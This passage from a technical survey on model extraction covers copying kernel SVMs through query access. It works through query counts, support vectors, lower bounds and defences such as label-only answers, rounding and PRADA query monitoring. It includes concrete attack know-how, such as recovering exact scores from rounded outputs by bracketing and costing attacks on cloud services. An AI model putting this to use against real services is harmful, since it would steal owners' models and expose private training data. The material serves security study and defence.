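Oliynyk and colleagues recommend practices that would resolve the question. They suggest comparing the number of queries each attack needs to reach the same performance, and testing each part of an attack separately, which here would mean adding copies trained on 1,001, 119, 48 and 166 uniformly drawn inputs. They also recommend counting the queries used for validation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume the attacker knows γ, and note that active learning can't speed up the search for it. A test with 400 held-out inputs would use more queries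 than their entire attack on three of the four datasets.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) measures an attack by the number of queries it makes per example in the victim's training data. If the victims trained on 70% of each dataset, as in the 2016 experiments, adaptive retraining used about two queries per training example on Mushroom, Breast Cancer and Diabetes. The paper's new method used between 0.2 and 0.3, which is an advantage if a service limits the number of queries, but it saves at most $5.43 per model at Google's 2016 price.

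### The copy made with 48 queries

The Adult result is the hardest to explain. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from 108 input coordinates. The copy trained on 48 queries agreed with the victim on 98.2% of inputs, more than the copy trained on 10,901 queries. Yet even a linear classifier would have 109 unknowns, more than twice the number of labels those 48 queries gave the attacker.

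Class imbalance is one possible explanation. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicts this matches the true labels about 76% of the time. Its agreement with the victim depends on how often the victim predicts the same. If the victim puts 20% of people in the higher class, the constant copy reaches 80% agreement, and a copy with 98.2% agreement must match the victim on at least 91% of those people. If the victim puts only 2% there, the constant copy already reaches 98%.

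The imbalance in the data alone therefore does not explain the result. The victim would also have to miss nearly all the high earners, which can happen to an SVM with badly chosen settings. Such a victim would help explain why more queries gave a worse copy. Training on thousands of artificial inputs near the boundary could make the copy predict high incomes too often for real people, while a copy trained on 48 inputs might hardly predict them at all.

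It is also possible that the victim uses only a few of the 108 coordinates, or that the 48 queries were lucky. The published comparison includes neither a constant copy nor the share of test inputs that the victim put in each class, and either would show whether the result is impressive. Until someone checks, the 227-fold ratio is weak evidence about how hard RBF SVMs are to copy, and the other three rows are more informative.

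### Choosing the wrong kernel

Some wrong guesses about the kernel lower the copy's agreement with the victim more than others. A linear copy of the circle victim can't do better than always answering +1, because any straight line that cuts off part of the circle cuts off more of the area outside it. Its agreement stays at 80% however many queries the attacker sends.

A quadratic copy of the victim with two circles looks much better, because it agrees with the victim on 95% of the square if it fits one circle and ignores the other. An ellipse drawn around both circles would agree on at most 92%. An attacker who wants free predictions might accept the 95% copy, but someone trying to get an input past a filter would learn nothing from it about half of the region labelled -1.

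An attacker who wrongly assumes an RBF kernel is safer than one who wrongly assumes another kernel, because an RBF SVM with enough training data can approximate any continuous boundary within a bounded region. However, the attacker needs more queries. For a quadratic victim with 30 coordinates, bracketing 495 boundary points takes about 11,400 queries and recovers the boundary almost exactly. An RBF copy trained on the same number of labels would still be an approximation. It would also fail outside the range of the queries, where its score returns to b but the true boundary may continue.

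An attacker who doesn't know the kernel can either try several with extract-and-test or first work out the type from slices of the boundary. Extract-and-test is simpler and compares the candidates directly by their agreement with the victim. But if two kernels give equally good copies, the attacker can't tell from this method which one the victim uses. This matters only if the attacker wants to recover the support vectors.

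### Using a neural network as the copy

The copy can also be a neural network. With one large enough hidden layer, it too can approximate any continuous boundary, and the attacker doesn't have to guess a kernel or γ. If the service rescales the inputs, the network's first layer can learn to compensate, which an RBF copy can't do.

Schmidl summarises an experiment of this kind from *How to Steal a Machine Learning Classifier with Deep Learning*. The attacker had an SVM label news articles from the Reuters-21578 collection and trained a neural network on those labels. With 859 labelled articles, the network disagreed with the SVM on about 2.56% of a separate test set. For a naive Bayes classifier, the figure was 2.10%.

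This result is weak evidence about nonlinear kernels because Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the target of this work as a linear separator. The attacker also had real articles from the same collection as the test set. As with Adult, the 2.56% error is hard to judge without knowing how often the victim assigns each label.

The reverse attack, training an SVM or naive Bayes classifier to copy a neural network, failed. Schmidl relates this to the ability of large enough neural networks to approximate any function. That can't be the whole explanation if the SVM had an RBF kernel, since such SVMs also have this ability. A linear kernel or too few labels would explain the failure better.

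A copy usually needs fewer queries if it is the same type of model as the victim. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a softmax regression model, a linear model that returned probabilities. When they assumed the right type, 530 queries gave a copy that predicted the same label as the victim on every tested input. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units had 111,005 parameters to fit, and after 5,300 queries it agreed with the victim on 99.5% of the inputs. The gap may differ for an RBF victim that returns only labels, but nobody seems to have measured it.

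Copies of a different type also tend to make different mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on the cleverhans machine learning security blog, argues that retraining mainly produces accurate copies, and that high agreement with the victim requires a different approach. If the attacker queries realistic inputs and the victim is right about most of them, the copy largely learns the original task. That suits an attacker who wants free predictions, but it makes the copy a worse guide to which inputs will fool the victim.

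### Results since 2019

Research on retraining has since turned mostly to neural networks. Oliynyk and colleagues counted 97 papers up to 2025 on copying a model's behaviour. Nearly half cover attacks on image classifiers, and the others include attacks on language models, graph networks, recommender systems and self-driving software. Among the image attacks, at most 11 papers make the same assumptions about what the attacker knows, so few of the reported query counts are comparable.

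Of the recent attacks, the one by Barzilai and colleagues is closest to the older work on RBF SVMs, but it needs scores and aims to recover training images. The 2016 and 2019 experiments still seem to be the only ones with published query counts for copying an RBF classifier from labels alone. Reith and colleagues copied an indoor positioning service with 854 queries, but that count is not comparable because the service returned numbers instead of labels.

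## How the kernel and the number of support vectors change the query cost

The published experiments on RBF SVMs cover a few datasets that differ in all three of the number of coordinates, γ and the number of support vectors, so they can't show how each one affects the number of queries needed. A natural first estimate of the number of queries is the number of unknowns the attacker has to find.

### Counting the unknowns

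A polynomial kernel of degree D has one coefficient for each product of at most D coordinates, for a total of (d + D)!/(d! D!). The RBF count in the table assumes that the attacker knows γ.

| Kernel | Unknowns | d = 30 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d + 1 | 31 | 101 |
| Quadratic | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 496 | 5,151 |
| Cubic | (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6 | 5,456 | 176,851 |
| RBF | m(d + 1) + 1 | 373 (m = 12) | 20,201 (m = 200) |

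The number of support vectors appears only in the last row. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, points out that a polynomial kernel SVM can always be rewritten with no more support vectors than its feature space has dimensions. An RBF model with distinct support vectors can't be reduced this way. If an owner retrains on more data and ends up with 5,000 support vectors at d = 30, a quadratic victim still has 496 coefficients, but an RBF victim now has 155,001 unknowns.

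An RBF model with few support vectors can have fewer unknowns than a polynomial one. At d = 30, an RBF model has more unknowns than a quadratic model once it reaches 16 support vectors, and more than a cubic model once it reaches 176.

The polynomial counts are upper limits, and a victim with few support vectors has fewer free numbers. With 30 coordinates and 12 support vectors, the coefficient matrix of a quadratic victim has rank 12 apart from the contribution of b, which leaves 307 free numbers instead of 496. The method that finds the span first uses this reduction. Ali and colleagues give its query count as proportional to dm, plus a term proportional to m³ for recovering a polynomial boundary. They estimate that fitting a cubic with 100 coordinates directly takes about a million boundary points, but that figure is d³ without the division by six, and the exact count is less than a fifth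 of it.

The limit of about 0.4d for quadratic victims doesn't apply to cubic ones, where finding the span first nearly always saves queries when m is below d. Using one normal per support vector and the same bracketing costs as before, the two methods take about

- span first: 22dm + 23(m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6 queries
- direct fit: 23(d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6 queries

At d = 100, the direct fit takes 4.1 million queries. Finding the span first takes about 650,000 with 50 support vectors, and it needs fewer queries than the direct fit for up to 98 support vectors.

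The number of unknowns is a good guide to the number of queries for polynomial kernels, where each unknown needs one score or one boundary point, but a poor guide to how many labels an attacker needs to retrain a copy of an RBF victim. In *Fast Prediction with SVM Models Containing RBF Kernels*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2014) trained an SVM on the Adult income data. The model had 11,834 support vectors with 122 coordinates each, or about 1.46 million unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues got over 99% agreement on average with 50(d + 1) labels, which would be 6,150 labels here, or one for every 237 unknowns. For small neural networks, they used 100 labels per parameter, an average of 108,200 per model, and got 99.16% agreement on test data.

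*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) reports a similar result for large image networks. It compared attacks on victims of three sizes, and the size made almost no difference. All three networks had far more parameters than the task required. An RBF SVM can likewise have far more support vectors than are needed to represent its boundary, and whether it does depends partly on γ.

### Wide kernels

With a small γ, the bumps are so wide that they overlap almost completely, and their sum is close to a simple polynomial. Claesen and colleagues used this to make SVMs faster. Expanding the squared distance in the RBF kernel gives

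f(x) = exp(-γ‖x‖²) g(x) + b

g(x) = α₁exp(-γ‖x₁‖²)exp(2γ x·x₁) + … + αₘexp(-γ‖xₘ‖²)exp(2γ x·xₘ)

They then replace each exp(2γ x·xᵢ) with the first three terms of its series, 1 + t + t²/2, where t = 2γ x·xᵢ. Each replacement is a quadratic polynomial in x, so g is also a quadratic polynomial, however many support vectors there are. At d = 30, g has 496 coefficients, so there are 497 unknowns including b.

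The replacement is accurate to within 3.05% for each term as long as |2γ x·xᵢ| is below 1/2. To avoid checking every support vector, Claesen and colleagues use a stricter condition that involves only the longest one:

γ < 1/(4‖x‖ · maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖)

Suppose an RBF SVM has the same support vectors as the circle victim. The longest has length √2, and the farthest corner of the square is 2√2 from the origin, so the condition holds everywhere in the square if γ is below 1/16.

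Small errors in the individual terms can still produce a large error in the score. Near the boundary, large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and the remaining error may be enough to change the label. The results on Adult, where the limit on γ was 0.018, show how often this happened.

| γ | Support vectors | Test inputs with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11,834 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 11,674 | 1.3% |
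| 0.10 | 11,901 | 3.5% |

At γ = 0.01, a model with 7,627 numbers agreed with an SVM with 1.46 million on 99.8% of the test inputs. Class imbalance can't explain this, because the SVM was right about 84.8% of people, compared with about 76% for always predicting the lower income class, so a constant copy would have agreed with it on at most 91%. Imbalance also wouldn't explain the Adult copy made with 48 queries if its victim was like this one. On another dataset, with 22 coordinates, Claesen and colleagues found that a quadratic version with 277 numbers gave different labels from an SVM with 4,044 support vectors in 0.46% of cases.

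They started with full access to the SVM, but the same approximation suggests an attack. At a boundary point the score is zero, and multiplying it by exp(γ‖x‖²) gives

g(x) + b exp(γ‖x‖²) = 0

If the attacker knows γ, this equation is linear in the coefficients of g and b, so the attacker can bracket boundary points and solve for the copy as with a quadratic kernel, adding one column for exp(γ‖x‖²). With 30 coordinates, this takes 496 boundary points, or about 11,400 queries, regardless of the number of support vectors. Nobody seems to have tried this attack. The approximation errors would act like bracketing errors, so the boundary points would have to be well spread, and bracketing them to six decimals would probably be unnecessary.

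The number of queries the attack needs grows quickly as γ rises. If no input or support vector is longer than R, then |2γ x·xᵢ| is at most 2γR². The table shows the degree needed to keep the error in each term at about 3% or less.

| 2γR² | Degree needed | Coefficients at d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 496 |
| 1 | 4 | 46,376 |
| 2 | 8 | 48,903,492 |

These are worst cases, because 2γ x·xᵢ reaches 2γR² only if x and xᵢ both have length R and point in the same direction. Claesen and colleagues note that this gets less likely as the number of coordinates grows. On data with 2,000 coordinates, only 0.53% of labels differed even though γ was 40% above their limit. Moving the origin to the middle of the data, as in the search for the span, also makes R smaller.

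The common default γ = 1/d is often wide in this sense. For two random inputs with 30 coordinates drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, 2γ x·xᵢ is typically around 0.12, well below 1/2. The figure will be higher for real inputs, which resemble each other more than random ones do.

If γ is smaller still, the boundary becomes almost flat. Each kernel value is then close to 1 - γ‖x - xᵢ‖², which contributes a term -γαᵢ‖x‖² to the score. SVM training makes the weights αᵢ sum to zero, so these terms cancel and leave only a linear function of x. The attacker can therefore copy the RBF SVM as a linear model with d + 1 unknowns, even if it has thousands of support vectors. This fits Keerthi and Lin's conclusion in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* that an owner who has searched thoroughly over γ and C doesn't need to try a linear SVM as well.

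### How many support vectors count

The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which contains the kernel value for every pair of support vectors, give a more gradual measure of how much each support vector adds. For two support vectors at distance 1 under an RBF kernel, the eigenvalues are 1 + exp(-γ) and 1 - exp(-γ). With γ = 0.01, they are about 1.99 and 0.01, so the kernel functions centered on the two support vectors are nearly identical and count as little more than one. With γ = 10, both eigenvalues are almost exactly 1, and the attacker has to find both functions.

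With more support vectors, the eigenvalues fall off at a rate that depends on 2γR². For an input of length R, the features of degree k make up a share

exp(-s) sᵏ/k!, where s = 2γR²

of the squared length of φ(x). When s = 0.5, the features up to degree two account for 98.6% of it, and the remaining infinitely many features hardly matter. When s = 10 they account for only 0.3%.

This also helps explain a disagreement about RBF SVMs. Other researchers had reported removing many support vectors from these models because the vectors were linearly dependent in feature space. Steinwart replied that distinct support vectors are never exactly dependent, so the removals must have come from repeated examples or numerical errors. With a wide kernel, the vectors are so close to dependent that a computer may well treat them as exactly dependent, and an attacker who only wants a good copy can do the same.

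*On the Complexity of Learning with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Shamir, 2014) implies that an attacker can't always replace a narrow kernel with a short list of features. It studies the kernel matrices that arise when inputs form many groups far apart compared with the kernel's width, and shows that these matrices have high rank and that learning from any low-rank approximation can give poor results. For kernel ridge regression, it proves that the rank may have to grow at least in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of regularisation. These bounds concern computation during training, not queries to a victim.

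### Islands

When the bumps are narrow and far apart, each can create its own island, a small region with one label surrounded by the other. Suppose b is negative and one support vector has a positive weight α greater than |b|, with all the others too far away to matter. The label is +1 wherever α exp(-γr²) exceeds |b|, where r is the distance to the support vector. The island is therefore a ball of radius

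r = √(ln(α/|b|)/γ)

If α is twice |b|, the radius is 0.83 when γ = 1 and 0.083 when γ = 100. An RBF victim with m support vectors can have up to m such islands, while a quadratic victim can have at most one.

A uniformly drawn query hits the island with a probability equal to its share of the input space. For an even number of coordinates and a cube with sides of length L, the probability is

p = π^(d/2)/(d/2)! · (r/L)ᵈ

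as long as the ball fits inside the cube. The attacker needs 1/p queries on average to hit it. For coordinates between -1 and 1, this gives:

| d | Chance per query, r = 1 | Chance per query, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00024% |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 30 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ |

The largest ball that fits in this cube has radius 1. In 30 dimensions, the attacker would still need about 5 × 10¹³ queries to hit it, which would cost about $25 billion at Google's 2016 price. Halving the radius or doubling the cube's sides divides the chance of a hit by 2ᵈ.

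Whether such islands exist depends on γ relative to typical distances. With γ = 1/d and α = 2|b|, the radius is 0.83√d, while a typical uniform input is only 0.58√d from the centre of the cube. A ball around the centre then contains nearly every input, so it isn't an island, and the attacker's first random query will almost certainly land in it. If γ is ten times as large, the ball shrinks and contains only about one uniform input in a billion at d = 30, so the attacker is very unlikely to find it with random queries.

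Missing an island that small has almost no effect on agreement over uniform inputs, but it matters if real inputs often fall there, for instance because all the fraudulent transactions in a dataset are similar. An attacker with realistic inputs can find such an island much more easily. If it contains 0.1% of real inputs, the attacker needs about 1,000 of them on average to hit it, regardless of the number of coordinates. The attacker can then use bracketing to find as many points on the island's edge as they want.

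Finding several islands takes longer, but the attacker doesn't need to find them all. Suppose there are 200 islands and each contains 0.1% of real inputs. After 3,000 realistic queries, each island has a 5% chance of being missed. The missed islands contain about 1% of real inputs in total, so the attacker can reach roughly 99% agreement if the copy is correct elsewhere.

Wang and Dughmi's theory of learning from chosen queries requires some knowledge of the input distribution. Without it, all the real inputs might lie where the learner never queried, and the learner would get nothing useful about them from the answers. But an attacker with plenty of labelled data may not need the victim. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, attackers with more than half of the data could copy image classifiers almost completely, but training on the true labels worked just as well. Queries are most useful to an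 attacker who has many realistic inputs but few labels.

Realistic inputs stop helping if γ is so large that the islands contain little more than the training examples. However, the victim then gives almost every new input the same label, so an owner who chooses γ by testing the SVM on held-out data would normally reject such a value.

### What determines the number of support vectors

The number of support vectors depends mainly on the amount of training data and on how much the classes overlap. Label noise has the same effect as overlap because both give similar inputs different labels. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on such data. For example, flipping 5% of the labels at random in an otherwise clean dataset gives a Bayes risk of 5%.

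Steinwart proved that, as an RBF SVM's training set grows, the share of examples that become support vectors is at least about the Bayes risk. When the data are noisy, the number of support vectors therefore grows in proportion to the training set. In a follow-up paper, *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines—Some Asymptotically Sharp Bounds*, Steinwart showed that for the standard SVM the share tends to twice the Bayes risk. This holds under mild conditions on the data, if the owner weakens the regularisation slowly enough as the training set grows.

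The lower bound follows from a limit on the weights:

1. The SVM's score approaches +1 or -1 at most inputs, with the sign that the best possible classifier would choose.
2. A training example with the wrong label is then 2 short of the score it should have, so the average penalty over all examples tends to twice the Bayes risk.
3. The sizes of the weights add up to at least this average penalty, in the scaling that Steinwart uses.
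4. In the same scaling, no weight can exceed 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. It therefore takes at least 2n times the Bayes risk to reach the total.

About half of these support vectors are the mislabelled examples. The others are nearby, correctly labelled examples that offset the mislabelled ones' effect on the score.

Claesen and colleagues' SVMs allow a rough check of the theorem's prediction. The Bayes risk of real data is unknown, but it can't exceed any classifier's true error rate, so the last column gives an approximate upper limit on the predicted value.

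| Data | Training examples | Support vectors | Share | Twice the test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, γ = 0.01 | 32,561 | 11,834 | 36% | 30% |
| Vehicle sensors | 78,823 | 25,722 | 33% | 27% |
| Epsilon | 100,000 | 36,988 | 37% | 22% |
| IJCNN 2001 | 49,990 | 4,044 | 8% | 5% |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 60,000 | 2,174 | 4% | 1% |

The noisier problems do have far larger shares of support vectors, but all five shares are above the predicted limit. The theorem describes very large training sets, and with finite data many correctly labelled examples near the boundary also become support vectors. Ali and colleagues' method requires fewer support vectors than coordinates, and none of the five SVMs meets this requirement.

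The penalty C also affects the number of support vectors. A small C puts a low cap on each weight, so the SVM needs more support vectors to build the same score. A large C tends to reduce their number if the classes are cleanly separated. On noisy data with a narrow kernel, a large C can instead make the SVM create a separate region around each mislabelled example.

The type of SVM can make an even bigger difference. If an SVM uses the squared hinge penalty instead of the usual hinge penalty, the share of training examples it stores tends to the probability that an input comes from a region where labels are noisy. For a least-squares SVM, the share tends to 1. If 5% of labels are flipped at random everywhere, a standard SVM stores about 10% of its training examples, and the other two types store nearly all of them. An attacker who fits an RBF model to exact scores from either of those two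 types has about ten times as many unknowns to find, but could also recover ten times as many training examples.

Support vectors caused by noise need not matter much to an attacker who only wants to copy the labels. Suppose the true boundary is a circle and 5% of the training labels are wrong. An RBF SVM has about 1,000 support vectors with 10,000 training examples, and about 10,000 with 100,000. If the owner chose γ and C well, the boundary is close to the circle in both cases. The labels the victim returns have no noise, and Steinwart proved that on noise-free data, the number of support vectors in an RBF SVM without the constant b grows more slowly than the training set. The copy may therefore need far fewer support vectors than the victim has.

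### Lower bounds on any attack

Some limits apply no matter how the attacker chooses queries. Each label has two possible values, so a fixed attack that receives q labels can produce at most 2^q different copies. Suppose the real inputs are N points, and victims of some type can label them in every possible way, which makes 2^N possible victims. An attack that reaches 99% agreement with all of them needs at least about 0.92N queries.

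The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For a polynomial kernel, it equals the number of coefficients. With 30 coordinates, the attacker therefore needs at least about 456 labels for a quadratic victim and 5,000 for a cubic one in the worst case. Solving for the coefficients takes about 25 times as many labels (11,400 for the quadratic and 125,000 for the cubic) because this method locates each boundary point to within a millionth.

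*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a stricter task. The learner receives positive examples, may also query any input, and must produce a copy that never labels a negative input positive. An attacker who needs inputs that are certain to pass a filter faces much the same task. The learner needs at least (V - 1)/9 examples and queries in total, where V is the VC dimension, even if the copy may miss a third of the positive inputs.

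With an RBF kernel, m inputs that are far apart compared with the kernel's width can have any combination of labels, because the classifier can put a separate positive region around any subset of them. The VC dimension is therefore at least m. Upper bounds for a fixed m are harder to find. Phillips and Pourmahmood-Aghababa (2023) show in *For Kernel Range Spaces a Constant Number of Queries Are Sufficient* that the VC dimension grows no faster than d² for scores made of two bumps with equal and opposite weights.

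By this bound, copying the worst possible RBF victim with 11,834 support vectors would take at least about 10,900 labels, more than the 6,150 in the earlier estimate for Adult. The two figures are consistent because the bound assumes that the label of one input gives no information about the others, whereas inputs from real datasets usually share labels with their neighbours.

An attack can also need many queries when the VC dimension is small. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with VC dimension 1, in which the label is +1 everywhere except possibly at one unknown point. If that point could be in infinitely many places, no finite number of queries can rule out its existence. Intervals on a line, like the earlier one from 0.700 to 0.701, are also hard to find. Wang and Dughmi show that the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. The same bound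 applies to an RBF SVM with one support vector and one coordinate, because it can return +1 on any interval.

They also construct a class of functions with four linear pieces for which finding the right function takes many queries, though two well-chosen ones would confirm it. Islands are similarly hard to find. One query can confirm an island at a known location, but if it could be in any of 1,000 places, each query that misses rules out only one of them, whereas each step of bracketing rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

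Wang and Dughmi conjecture that the number of queries needed grows only with log(1/ε) exactly when a fixed number of queries can always halve the possible labellings of any finite set of inputs. They have proved that this condition is sufficient, but have proved that it is necessary only for classes that are close to the theoretical optimum. They say the theory is much less developed for nonlinear classes than for linear ones. For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a method that takes about 2d log(1/ε) queries in practice, where ε is the error in the weight vector. No comparable formula exists for RBF SVMs in terms of d, m and γ.

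### Experiments on the same data

No published experiment seems to vary only the kernel, γ or m on one dataset and count the labels needed to reach a given level of agreement, so the comparisons above rest on derivations and results from separate studies.

Barzilai and colleagues used exact scores to attack models with four kernels. Their attack recovered training images best from the Laplace kernel, followed by the RBF kernel. It did worse on the cubic kernel and the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks. This ranking may not hold for copying predictions, since an attacker can recover a cubic model's score exactly if the model has few enough coordinates.

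Claesen and colleagues' three SVMs for the Adult data would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, because their values of γ differ by a factor of ten but their numbers of support vectors differ by only 2%. Retraining copies of all three with the same query budgets would show how much γ matters when m hardly changes. An experimenter could vary m instead by flipping some training labels and adjusting C to keep the boundary roughly where it was.

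## Withholding or rounding scores, and watching queries

The owner of a kernel SVM can make these attacks harder by returning less information with each answer, or can try to detect and stop them. The simplest way to return less information is to return only labels.

### Returning only labels

The table shows how many queries an attacker needs with scores or probabilities, and how many with labels alone. The first two rows are averages that Tramèr and colleagues measured in 2016, and the other two follow from the calculations in earlier sections.

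| Victim | With scores | With labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 | 2,050 | 50 |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | 100 |
| Circle victim | 6 | 112 | 19 |
| Quadratic kernel, 30 coordinates | 496 | 11,400 | 23 |

Withholding scores makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Even 26,000 queries cost only $13 at Google's 2016 price. For a polynomial kernel, withholding scores multiplies the number of queries needed by nearly the same factor whatever the size of the model, because the attacker replaces each score with one boundary point, which takes about 23 queries to find.

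With an RBF kernel, returning only labels protects the training data much better than it protects the model's predictions from being copied. The attacks that recovered digits and photographs all used scores, but 2,050 labels were enough on average to build a copy with over 99% agreement with the original model.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) attacked neural networks that recognise digits and traffic signs. Returning labels instead of probabilities barely changed how well the copy agreed with the victim, but it made the copy less useful for finding altered inputs that also fool the victim.

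Withholding scores also makes the service less useful to honest customers. A hospital that wants to see its riskiest patients first can't rank them by label alone. Rounding is a compromise because the customer still gets a rough score.

### Rounding the answers

In 2016, BigML returned probabilities with five decimals and Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on softmax models with probabilities rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the resulting copies were still far better than copies retrained from labels alone.

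The effect of rounding depends on the type of model. For example, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on several decision trees. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a kernel SVM, but we can work out much of what would happen.

Suppose the circle victim returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and the attacker sends the same six queries as before.

| Query | True score | Rounded probability | Score the attacker computes |
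|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | -1 | 0.27 | -0.995 |
| (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.944 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.995 |

Solving the equations gives the copy 0.985u² + 0.985v² + 0.020uv - 0.995. Its boundary is an ellipse between 1.00 and 1.01 from the origin, so the copy agrees with the victim on 99.8% of the square.

The attack works this well because the queries are far apart. If the four queries on the axes are at distance h from the origin, the coefficient of u² is

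c₁ = (f(h, 0) + f(-h, 0) - 2f(0, 0))/(2h²)

If rounding changes each score by at most e, c₁ is off by at most 2e/h², which is e/2 when h = 2 but 200e when h = 0.1. Suppose the service rounds scores to one decimal and the attacker uses h = 0.1. The true score at each of the four queries on the axes is -0.99, so the service returns -1.0 for all of them and for the origin. The attacker's copy is then 2uv - 1, whose boundary is a hyperbola instead of a circle. Equations that amplify small errors like this are called ill-conditioned, and the attacker can usually avoid them by spreading the queries out, as with boundary points.

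### Rounding and RBF support vectors

Spreading the queries doesn't help as much with an RBF kernel, because wide, overlapping bumps are hard to tell apart wherever the queries are placed. With three support vectors in a row, 1 apart, and γ = 0.01, raising the two outer weights by 0.1 and lowering the middle one by 0.2 changes the score by at most 0.002 anywhere. If the service rounds to two decimals, the original and altered models return the same score on at least about 80% of inputs.

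Rounding protects the training data in an RBF SVM more than it protects the predictions. A change of 0.002 in the score hardly matters to an attacker who wants predictions, because it can flip a label only where the score is almost zero. But if the attacker wants the support vectors, which are training points, the error in the middle weight is 100 times as large as the error in the score, and the positions of the support vectors are uncertain in the same way.

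Narrow bumps are easier to tell apart, but rounding can hide them from distant queries. At distance r, a support vector of weight α adds α exp(-γr²) to the score. With k decimals, a contribution below half a unit in the last place disappears if nothing else affects the score there. This happens beyond

r = √(ln(2α·10ᵏ)/γ)

With α = 1 and γ = 1, a support vector can be detected from queries up to 3.15 away when scores have four decimals, and up to 2.30 away when they have two. In two dimensions, removing those two decimals nearly halves the area where such queries can fall. With 30 coordinates, it shrinks the volume by a factor of about 12,000, so random queries are much less likely to land there.

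Rounding gives weak protection with the common default γ = 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. For 30 coordinates between -1 and 1, rounding to two decimals hides a support vector of weight 1 only from queries more than 12.6 away. The farthest corners of the cube are 11.0 apart, so the attacker can detect the support vector from anywhere in it. A support vector with a weight below 0.005 can be too weak to show up even when the attacker queries its exact position. Where the contributions of several support vectors overlap, though, even a tiny one can push the total over a rounding threshold.

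### Getting the missing decimals back

The attacker can turn these thresholds into exact scores. Suppose the circle victim rounds its scores to one decimal place and returns -0.5 at (0.7, 0) and -0.4 at (0.8, 0). The rounded score changes where the true score is exactly -0.45, so some point between those two has that score.

Bracketing between the two inputs works as it does at the decision boundary. After 17 halvings, or 19 queries including the two end points, the attacker knows that the answer changes at about (0.741620, 0), and so knows the score there to within a millionth.

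Rounding therefore increases the number of queries the attacker needs but doesn't limit the precision of the scores they can recover. Each decimal the owner removes adds three or four halvings to the search for each exact score. For the 500 stored CIFAR-10 images discussed earlier, the theorem required just over 1.5 million exact scores. If the service returned two decimals, recovering each score to six decimals would take about 16 queries, raising the cost from about $770 to about $12,000. This assumes the service accepts fractional pixel values and that points on the thresholds are as useful to the fit as random ones.

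Returning only a label is the extreme case of rounding, with a single threshold at zero. Rounding scores to "low", "medium" and "high" leaves two thresholds. An attacker who knows their values can use points on each one to learn about the scale of the weights, which labels alone can't reveal.

### Rounding the model's parameters

An owner can also round the model's learned parameters. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, tested this against an attacker who has the training data and the parameters and wants to find the regularisation constant λ used in training. Training minimises the total penalty on the training examples plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity.

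At the minimum, a small change in any parameter leaves this total almost unchanged. This condition gives one equation per parameter, with λ as the only unknown, and the attack solves them by least squares. For an SVM with the usual hinge penalty, the equations imply that every training example that incurs a penalty has a weight of size 1/(2λ), which is the constant C from the section on retraining. For example, if the largest weights are ±0.5, λ is 1.

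Wang and Gong accurately estimated values of the hyperparameter λ from 0.001 to 1,000 for every type of model they tried, including SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. An attacker who only wants to copy an SVM doesn't need λ, but a customer of a training platform can use it to save money. In a test on Amazon with logistic regression, Wang and Gong let the platform choose λ on 3% of the training data, extracted λ, and reused it to train on all the data. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the accuracy was within 1% of the full-price model's.

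Wang and Gong rounded the parameters to between one and five decimals. Rounding to one decimal reduced accuracy by less than 2% in relative terms and made the estimates of λ worse for every model. The SVM with the usual hinge penalty gained the least protection. On the Madelon dataset, the error in λ grew by a factor of about 100 for a linear SVM with this penalty, and by about a million with the squared hinge penalty. They found the same ordering among kernel models.

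Unlike rounding answers, rounding parameters changes the model once, and the service can then return exact scores from the changed model. Suppose the owner of the circle victim rounds the four weights of 1/4 down to 0.2. The score becomes 0.8‖x‖² - 1.2, so the boundary moves out to radius 1.22 and the model disagrees with the original on about 10% of the square. The attacker's six queries recover this new score exactly, so the rounding makes the model worse but no harder to copy.

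### Watching one account

Instead of changing the answers, the owner can look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. The test that Juuti and colleagues proposed, called PRADA, uses the distances between one customer's queries:

1. For each new query, record the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label. To save memory, the test compares it only with a selection of the earlier queries.
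2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that are over three standard deviations from the average.
3. Compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve and lower when they don't.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a chosen threshold.

Watching queries may reveal an attack because honest queries vary naturally, while many attacks place new queries at fixed distances from old ones. In bracketing, an extreme example, each new query is half as far from the ends of the segment as the one before.

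Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA only on neural networks. On a digit classifier, it took 120 to 140 queries to detect attacks that alter real images in fixed steps, and it raised no false alarms. On a traffic sign classifier, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold detected that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent several pictures of the same sign while approaching it.

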